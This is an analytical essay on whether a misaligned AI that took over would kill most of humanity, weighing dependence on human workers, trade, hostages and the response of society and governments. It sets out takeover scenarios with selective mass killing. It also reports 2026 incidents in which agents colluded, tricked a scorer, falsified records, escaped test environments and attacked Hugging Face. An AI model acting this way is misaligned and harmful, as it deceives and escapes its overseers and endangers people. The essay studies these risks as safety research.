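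Within six months, 10% of humanity has died, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later the disease returns in people who had received treatment, and factories start producing humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to make itself far more intelligent. In about a week it develops molecular machines that make people and the robots unnecessary. The remaining people then die, probably because Sable kills them deliberately, though Yudkowsky and Soares say they might instead die as a side effect of its use of the planet.

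Sable begins killing people years before it is self-sufficient, because it spares the workers it needs and lets others die. Since more deaths follow the first 10%, the pandemic would count as mass death under the 2022 tournament's definition while Sable still depended on human labour. Its decision also fits the inequality above, because the possible rival lowers its chance of surviving a long wait and a selective attack endangers it much less than an indiscriminate one.

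Neither story is evidence of how likely these events are. Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of theirs illustrative, and present only the ending as a prediction. AI 2027 professes no particular attachment to its scenario and describes its account of the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans as a guess. But the stories show that an AI's dependence on people is compatible with everybody dying a few years later. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, which follows the same sequence, AI systems win a global war, keep the surviving humans comfortable, and secretly build enough robots for a self-contained economy. They then use the living world, including the people, as fuel and building material.

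### When dependence gives no protection

An AI might wrongly believe that it was self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. If Lee is right about undocumented knowledge, an AI could easily misjudge whether it still needed those workers. It might kill nearly everyone and then break down a few years later because it could not make a part it needed. The breakdown would help any survivors but would come too late to prevent mass death.

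Other systems may not plan that far ahead, or may have no need to survive. In the AI 2027 scenario, individual copies of one AI don't mind being shut down, although the group tries to preserve itself. An AI whose goal was to finish a single task could accept a power cut the week after it finished. The timing argument applies to systems with lasting goals. Less capable AIs are probably less likely to have such goals, but they are also the least able to kill billions of people.

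Dependence on human workers also does not restrain an AI that obeys someone who wants mass death. Critch and Tsimerman describe terrorists who want to end humanity and use AI to rehearse their attack in simulations. The prospect of losing their AI is unlikely to deter people who are willing to die themselves. In another of their stories, countries give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation that take no account of who will maintain the drones after a war, and the fighting escalates until almost everyone is dead.

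A ruler who wanted to stay in power would have more reason to spare workers, but that reason would end in the same way as the AI's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans.

Even a cautious, far-sighted AI has a reason to protect only the people it needs. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the AI needs a million people, 100,000 or 1,000, because it could find a thousand by coercion or by recruiting volunteers. The table shows what would happen if the AI killed everyone except the workers it needs and the people who support them. It starts from 50 million workers, in line with her guess for today, and assumes for illustration that each worker needs four others to provide things such as food and medical care.

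| Workers the AI needs | People it spares | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 250 million | 97% |
| 1 million | 5 million | 99.94% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 99.994% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 99.99994% |

At today's level of dependence, an AI that could choose its victims perfectly might kill 97% of humanity and keep its workforce. In reality it could not choose so precisely, because the 50 million workers buy their food, clothes and spare parts from a world economy that employs billions, and that economy would probably collapse long before 97% of people had died. The lower rows become more realistic as an AI builds its own supply chain, as in the special zones of AI 2027.

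An AI that spared people for their labour would spare few in remote places, since it would have no use for the labour of an uncontacted tribe. Those people would have to rely on their remoteness to survive. The AI would know where all its workers lived, however, and could kill them as soon as its robots had learned their jobs.

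## Would people still be useful once machines could do their work?

An AI that could run its whole economy without people might still find uses for some of them. It could trade with them, keep promises to human allies, hold hostages, study people, or offer them to other civilisations that value them. These uses would protect very different numbers of people. An AI that kept a few thousand research subjects would prevent extinction, but almost everyone else could still die.

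### Trading with a much more capable partner

Machines that do every job better than people could still have a reason to trade with them. Economists have understood this principle, which they call comparative advantage, since the early nineteenth century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Workers in the imaginary country of Freedonia make both hotdogs and buns faster than workers in Sylvania, and both countries want 30 of each.

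| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Work for 30 of each, without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Work for 30 of each, with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns in 8 hours and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, which it would have needed 9 hours to make itself. Sylvania makes those hotdogs in 15 hours and gets buns that it would have needed 20 hours to make. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns per hotdog, although its workers are slower at making both, and the two countries both gain if a hotdog trades for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns.

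*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. Any computing power it uses to steer a maintenance robot is lost to the search for primes, so it might hire people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. A more capable AI would lose more primes for every hour of computing it diverted, so greater ability alone would not end the trade.

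People who doubt that humans would still be useful to AI often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want, not because they have nothing to offer. A million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and she estimates that for $5 a day they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes. An AI, unlike us with ants, could tell people what it wanted. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of its way, which might use fewer of the AI's resources than killing them.

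So weakness alone doesn't make a creature useless. But ants can do many things that people can't, and Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. An offer by people to move away is also worth little if the AI's industry eventually needs all the land.

### Would a wage cover the cost of living?

Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. The gains may be too small to live on, and the stronger side may have a better option. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If it could save ten hours by taking over Sylvania's fields, it would do better to drive the Sylvanians out. As Yudkowsky notes, European colonists did not necessarily find Native Americans' labour more profitable than their land. They bought furs and deerskins from them for generations and took most of the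 land anyway. His other example is horses, whose work no longer always paid for their hay once people had cars. (Horses did not die out, partly because people enjoy riding and racing them.)

Wages could fall in the same way. An employer has no economic reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same job. If a machine could do a day's work for $2 and a day's food cost $5, a person paid $2 a day could not live on that wage. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall this far once AI can replace workers in every task, even though average wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

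People's economic value might fall suddenly. In a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says wages will probably rise until automation passes some threshold, and then collapse. While people still do essential tasks that machines can't, their labour is scarce and pays well. After the threshold, too few of these tasks remain to employ everybody. People could therefore be most valuable to the machine economy shortly before they became almost worthless to it.

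In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off even if machines can do their work, because people earn income from investments as well as wages. They wrote it for Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation. Even if they are right about an economy under human laws, an AI that had taken over could ignore people's property rights and keep the profits.

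A rough calculation shows how valuable a person's work would have to be. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 0.2 hectares per person. If that land yields 3.5 tonnes of grain per hectare, which is typical for wheat, one person's share produces 700 kilograms a year. At 14 megajoules per kilogram, that averages about 310 watts of food energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the land feeds one person with plenty left over to cover waste, seed and animal feed.

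If the AI put solar panels on half of the same plot, they would produce an average of 36,000 watts, more than 100 times as much energy as the grain. This assumes the same average sunlight (180 watts per square metre) and panel efficiency (20%) used earlier for an AI economy. If an AI chip needs 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the panels could run 25 chips day and night. The person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than the work of those 25 chips.

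Few people would pass that test, but an AI that wanted human labour could feed its workers more efficiently. If factories turned electricity into food at 5% efficiency, feeding one person would take 2,000 watts, about as much as one and a half chips use. Clothes, housing and medical care would add to this, but the energy needed to keep a person alive still depends heavily on how the AI does it.

The calculation also assumes that the AI has spare chips. Salib and Goldstein think much depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need chips to survive, so an AI short of chips can gain by trading food and energy for people's work. But an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again.

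That may be true for a while. But a self-sufficient AI can make both more chips and more power stations, and if it keeps building them on Earth, it will eventually run short of the land and sunlight that people also need.

### Would trade pay an AI better than conflict?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They reason that people and AIs would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if they ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

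A promise not to attack would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. If each exchange of goods or services earns both sides 3 points and they can keep trading indefinitely, then after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 1% less to an AI than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 300 points in total. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. The attacker's prize is also fixed in the model, but an AI that won a war could keep using the land and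 power stations it had captured for as long as the trade would have lasted.

War destroys resources, which is another reason for peace. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. A much stronger AI would offer less. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect 98% from fighting and would have no reason to leave people more than about 2%. If people kept 2% of the world's cropland, they could feed about 160 million people at today's 0.2 hectares per person.

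Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious violence, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But nobody in these studies could replace the other side's workers with machines or expect to win a war with almost no losses.

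Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could go to war without loss and had nothing to gain from trade. They expect rights to help with AIs of moderate power, and would forbid those AIs from improving themselves without human oversight. Even then, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by trading. Their model also treats humanity as a single player, whereas a real AI might get nearly all the benefits of trade from a small part of the population and have no economic reason to spare the rest.

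### Allies, hostages, research subjects and goods

An AI trying to take over might promise to spare the people who help it. If a million people helped and the promise extended to four relatives each, it would cover five million people, about 0.06% of humanity. A promise to a whole country would cover more. But nobody could force the AI to keep its word once it had won. It would still have a reason to keep it if it expected to need people's trust again, or if other AIs might refuse to deal with it after seeing it cheat.

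Hostages are useful to an AI only while somebody who cares about them has something the AI wants. During a struggle for power, an AI could threaten cities to make governments surrender, which might make billions of people hostages. After a takeover, it could use such threats only against other AIs or civilisations that cared about people. The AI would not need many hostages, and it might harm some of them to make its threats believable. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt briefly mentions this kind of threat and thinks it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

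An AI might want to study people to learn how intelligent creatures evolve or how other civilisations might behave. A few thousand people would be enough for most experiments. An AI interested in languages and cultures might want more, but 100 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would be only 700,000 people. The AI would no longer need people for research if it learned enough to simulate them accurately.

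Finally, an AI that spread through space might meet a civilisation that wanted people alive and would give it something in return for them. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, a deal between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other's actions. An AI might reason that beings far beyond its reach care about creatures like us, and that they would do something it wants if they predicted it would spare us. In both cases, people are useful to the AI because somebody else cares about them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that these trading partners would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings of another kind could not replace us. They might also accept detailed records instead of living people.

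The table shows how many would die if an AI spared people for one purpose only. The numbers of people are illustrations, not estimates.

| Purpose | People the AI spares | Share of humanity that dies |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 1 billion | 88% |
| Hostages | 80 million | 99% |
| Alliance | 5 million | 99.94% |
| Research | 5,000 | 99.99994% |
| Exchange with other civilisations | 5,000, or none if records are enough | 99.99994% or 100% |

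An AI would have to spare more than four billion people to keep the death toll below half of humanity. Trade might give it a reason to spare that many, and hostage-taking might for a short time. The other purposes would not, but they are reasons to expect the partial outcome instead of extinction.

### How cheap would it be to spare people?

Usefulness protects people only until the AI finds something that works better or uses fewer resources. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them even if they were useless, provided that doing so took few enough resources.

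Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up extremely little by keeping people alive. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would eventually spread to other galaxies, and because the universe is expanding, each year of delay would put some of them permanently out of reach. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ultimately reach. It would lose more by preserving Earth's environment, though probably still less than a billionth, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build the shelters, then pause while people moved in.

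Yudkowsky agrees that sparing us would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, but he doesn't think that an AI would therefore do it. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the energy by leaving a gap for us. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault can afford to give someone $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that did want to keep us alive could do so with very little energy, since eight billion human bodies run on only 800 gigawatts.

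The disagreement is therefore mostly about motive. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might come to care about people through its training, or might spare them because of trade with others who care. He guesses that an AI that has taken over is about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive of either kind. If it does, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 70%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The reader who doubted that other civilisations would trade for our survival put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10% to 15%, mostly from possible trade with aliens. He gave only about 1% to an AI caring because of its training, since he expects that developers who could instil real concern for people could also prevent a takeover.

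### When a slight motive is not enough

A small share of an AI's resources may still be a huge amount. If a billion galaxies are within its reach, a billionth of them is one galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars. The same reader gave an example in which an AI loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would then lose 8 billion points by killing eight billion people, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. It would give up Earth, the Sun and much else to avoid killing everyone, but not a galaxy, which is worth 100 trillion points. In this example, the AI would spare everyone only if that took less than about a ten-trillionth of its resources.

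An AI that cared slightly about people might instead be willing to give up a fixed share of whatever it has for them. Many people are like this. Even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everybody on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Whether a slight motive would save anyone therefore depends on its kind as well as its strength.

An impatient AI could have to give up far more to spare people. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose almost 1% of what it wanted from a month's delay, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

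Competition between AIs could have the same effect. If rival AI economies doubled every year, one that paused for a month to protect people would end up about 6% smaller than if it had not paused. The rivals could avoid falling behind one another by all agreeing to pause, but Greenblatt thinks they might fail to coordinate. An AI might also never get around to sparing people. He notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it.

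An AI that cares slightly about something human may not care about living people. It could prefer uploads, digital copies of people's brains, which Greenblatt thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. He counts uploading people without their consent as death if they would object to it on reflection. The AI's concern could also be so distorted that crude simulations of people would satisfy it better than real people. One reader imagined simulations that only praise the AI all day.

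Even an AI that wanted living people might not want all of them. An AI that cared about each person's survival would try to save everyone, but one that cared only about the survival of the species could keep a few thousand people in a shelter and let the others die.

A slight motive to spare people would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Suppose killing billions of people raised an AI's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. An AI that would give up at most a billionth of its resources to spare them would gain about a million times more than that by killing them. It might then keep the survivors alive, because doing so after the takeover would take almost none of its resources.

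## Would governments and the public stop an AI in time?

An AI that is trying to take over has a reason to kill people as long as they can stop it. According to the argument from societal response, people probably would stop it soon enough to save most lives. They would have several chances. Developers can decline to release a dangerous system. If they release it anyway, somebody may notice that it is misbehaving, and its operators or a government may be able to shut it down. If that fails, people can still try to protect one another from the attack.

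### Four stages of response

| Stage | What must hold for it to save lives | Deaths if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Caution before deployment | Tests reveal the danger, and every developer who could release such a system holds back | None |
| Detection | Somebody notices what the AI is doing, and takes it seriously, while people can still act | None by itself, since containment must follow |
| Containment | People know where the AI is running and can switch it off there | From none to very many, depending on how far an attack has gone |
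| Protection once an attack has begun | Warnings, shelter, medicine and food reach people before the attack does | Possibly billions |

Caution by developers saves the most lives, but it works only if even the least careful developer is cautious. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that as more companies and countries become able to build dangerous systems, the chance grows that at least one will be overconfident or reckless. If ten developers could each release such a system, and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35%.

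For an AI to kill most of humanity, all four stages have to fail, and a failure at one stage probably makes failure at the later ones more likely. An AI that can fool its developers' tests can probably also fool the people who monitor it later, and an AI that goes undetected has more time to make itself hard to shut down. If each stage failed 30% of the time, independently of the others, all four would fail in fewer than 1% of cases. If caution failed 30% of the time, and the later stages failed 60%, 80% and 90% of the time when every earlier stage had failed, all four would fail in about 13% of cases.

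### Do early failures lead to correction?

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI seeking power in ways nobody intended and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Sometimes this is easy, for example if a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

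Carlsmith expects many of the easy cases to come first. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and they are worse at judging when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where somebody can stop them. Researchers would learn from these early failures, which he calls warning shots, that their training methods were not working. More serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening enough one might lead to worldwide bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times. There are some precedents. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans.

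However, people can notice a problem without solving it. A company that penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that the company can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so developers could see less misbehaviour and wrongly conclude that the systems had become safer. Even if every cautious developer knew that a kind of system was dangerous, others might use it for profit or military advantage, which would put pressure on the cautious ones to do the same. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

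There may also be only a narrow range of abilities in which an AI can do enough damage to alarm governments but cannot yet avoid correction. If AI improves slowly, systems might stay in that range for years, and the world could learn from several failures. But they might pass through it in months if AI systems are speeding up AI research.

Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that correction would fail and AI systems' power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone, given that some dangerous systems had already sought power in ways that caused more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The estimate also assumes that by 2070 companies can build AI systems that plan strategically, that they have strong incentives to do so, and that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

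He also allows for some correction at an earlier step. He gives only a 65% chance that the dangerous systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before then. Multiplying 65% by 40% gives 26%, so even when the technical problem is hard and the incentives are strong, he thinks humanity keeps some of its power in about three cases out of four. Societal response isn't the only reason, because some of those systems may lack the abilities or long-term goals to do so much damage.

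These figures come from the first version of his report, in 2021. A year later, he raised his overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. If he changed only the figure for correction, it would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%. He may have changed several figures, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how little the 40% can be relied on.

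His probability also concerns who holds power, not how many people die. An AI could permanently disempower humanity and leave most people alive, and a successful correction could come after a disaster that had killed millions.

### How quickly did people notice the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

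Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. They published their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were sending one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on their test, most of them by learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

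| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff see signs that agents are leaving their test environments |
| Early July | Agents cause an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems |
| 8 July | An agent sets up the message board that the others will use |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
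| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI first detected something suspicious six days after the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) shows that Hugging Face had published its own announcement three days before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). They also continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. So a company with some of the world's best AI researchers took more than a week to notice an attack by misbehaving agents on its own computers.

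This small test counts against Carlsmith's argument. The signs in May were a warning shot two months before the attack, but they did not prevent it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators focused on the week of the attack, so their work does not explain why the earlier signs were not enough.

In OpenAI's defence, the conditions were artificial. OpenAI says in its report that its product guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident is better evidence about how AI companies run their tests than about how well they monitor the systems they sell. But this is OpenAI's own claim, and its agreement with the investigators did not let them examine how effective its safeguards were.

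Two other incidents took longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

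These are delays in disclosure, and the companies may have detected the incidents much sooner. A company might reasonably want to understand an incident before announcing it. But governments and potential victims can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about, so the whole delay matters for them.

Understanding the July attack was also hard. The investigators had six days to get through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that they don't believe that agent deceived them but can't confirm this. More than 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications that the investigators found were obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.

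METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without such investigations, a company can stop an incident but not learn why its models behaved as they did, and the next model may do the same thing more skilfully.

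### What did companies and governments do about it?

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company gave up some work and probably a good deal of money by doing so. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring.

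On 20 September, less than four weeks after that report, an agent in a training run again got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

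The shelved release is the best example so far of caution before deployment. A company under heavy commercial pressure held back a product because tests revealed a problem. The repeated escape is evidence for Cotra's view that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if companies do nothing else. She pointed out that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for whatever gaps remain.

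Governments did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). New York has a binding law on the most capable models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, but Mondaq reported its final form in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. In the European Union, a law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days after OpenAI's announcement, so the law can't have been a reaction to it.

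Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists thought comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risks were unlikely within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical about most of the options as the survey went on. They saw most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising options. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) judged that society's response did not match the possible speed of AI progress, and that existing rules barely addressed autonomous systems.

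The specialists gave their answers before any of the incidents of 2026, and a worse incident could prove them wrong. The forecasters in the 2023 project who lowered their estimates because of the public reaction to GPT-4 expected this kind of change. So far, companies have changed course within weeks, but the laws that apply to them have hardly changed.

### Would a lethal attack allow the same response?

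All of these incidents ended without reported deaths, and the people dealing with them had time to respond. OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July and could then spend another five weeks on its technical report. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI kills most of humanity within hours. A response that takes eight days would be useful against an AI that gains power over several years, but it would come too late to stop an attack that fast.

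It also mattered that OpenAI owned or rented the computers its agents were running on, because this allowed it to pause them. If an AI had copied itself elsewhere, the copies would keep running even if its developer stopped training new models. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that people could get rid of such copies only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. That would also cut off hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so a government would hesitate to do it until it was sure of the danger, and by then it might be too late.

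Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their tampering with records was aimed at the scorer. An AI that planned to kill billions of people would have a much stronger reason to hide its plans from anyone who could interfere. Today's systems are still bad at hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, as Axios noted, and these are the abilities that would make an attack hard to stop.

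The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody found. If people have found three, there may have been three in total or thirty, and those three aren't enough to tell which. People who judge how well society detects dangerous AI by looking only at detected cases will always conclude that it does very well, because the missed cases aren't counted.

Some of the differences make the incidents look worse than a real emergency would be. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it normally uses. Hackers also break into technology companies regularly, and governments had no obvious reason to treat the incidents as a threat to people's lives. If an AI killed ten thousand people, governments would probably be willing to take measures that nobody would consider over stolen code. Those measures would help if the first lethal attack was small or failed, but not if the AI waited until it could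 kill nearly everyone in its first attack.

The incidents of 2026 are therefore decent evidence about how people respond to clumsy misbehaviour by systems they still control, but weak evidence about whether people would stop a fast or well-hidden attack in time.

### How many people can a late response save?

Some governments have begun to rehearse for disasters involving AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants, including senior government officials and analysts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which suggests that they did not think existing systems would give them enough time.

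They disagreed about much else. Their recommendations depended on whether they thought AI fundamentally changed biological threats or just made existing ones somewhat worse, and whether they preferred to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. In a real emergency, officials would have to settle these questions in days. RAND suggests that governments prepare playbooks in advance.

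The exercises only partly resemble an attack by a misaligned AI, because the virus in the scenario escapes by accident and nothing is trying to defeat the response. An AI behind the outbreak could release the disease again in places that had stopped it, or interfere with the warning systems that participants wanted most. The exercises also recorded what officials would want to do, not how many lives that would save.

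An epidemic illustrates the effect of delay. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people by the time anyone could first notice it, and the total number infected doubles every three days, roughly as fast as COVID-19 spread in many cities before restrictions.

| Delay before the response begins | People infected by then |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 week | 5,000 |
| 2 weeks | 25,000 |
| 4 weeks | 645,000 |
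| 8 weeks | 416 million |

Each week of delay makes the outbreak about five times as large. After eight weeks, only about 5% of humanity would have been infected, and a response that stopped all further spread would save the other 95%. At the same rate of growth, half of humanity would be infected about ten days later. A very late response could therefore still save most people, but nearly all the infections would occur in the last part of the delay.

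Real epidemics don't keep doubling at a steady rate. They slow down as people fall ill, stay at home or become immune, and no response stops the spread all at once. But COVID-19 showed that acting early makes a large difference. The places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it avoided the excess deaths that other places suffered.

COVID-19 also shows how a slow response can succeed against a mild threat. The first large vaccination campaigns began in December 2020, about a year after doctors first reported the disease. They could still protect many people because most of humanity had not yet been infected and the virus killed only a small share of those it infected. A response that took a year would be much less likely to work against a disease that killed nearly everyone, although the public would probably act faster than it did against COVID-19.

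Protective measures are least effective against the slower dangers that would follow an AI taking control of the planet. If a self-sufficient AI filled the world with machines and the temperature rose, there would be no outbreak to stop, and shelters would save people only as long as the AI left them alone. Governments and the public would have to act before the takeover to prevent this.

### Does AI strengthen the defence or outwait it?

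AI could also help people defend themselves. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters argued that AI could improve security as well as damage it, and Carlsmith expects that by the time dangerous systems exist, other AI systems will help people detect and constrain them. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI plans to monitor its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before they act.

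Whether an AI's attack succeeds depends on the defences it meets as well as its own abilities. An AI that could break into any computer system today might fail against systems that equally capable AIs had spent a year repairing. The attacker might also have to deal with other misaligned AIs with different goals. An AI that needs a lot of equipment will find it hard to build laboratories and factories unnoticed.

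One reply in Hadshar's summary of the tournament is that an AI may need to succeed only once. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, an AI that can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But, as in Carlsmith's case for correction, an AI that fails may not get another try. If people had a 20% chance of finding and shutting it down after each failed attempt, its chance of ever succeeding would be less than 5%.

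The benefit shrinks if people catch one AI and then build another like it. With 20 such systems in a row, the chance that at least one succeeds goes back up to about 63%. People therefore have to change how developers build the next system as well as remove the last one.

AI systems used for defense also have to be trustworthy, and the July attack gives reason to doubt that they would be. OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments, but hundreds of them still helped one another instead of raising the alarm. Most of the activity came from one of the two models involved, and all of the agents were working on the same kind of test, so they had similar reasons to cheat. AI systems from rival companies with different tasks might be less willing to cooperate, but a government that asked one AI to watch another would need better evidence of this than anyone has now. If a trustworthy AI is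 slower or less capable than a reckless one, defenders who insist on trustworthy systems will be at a disadvantage.

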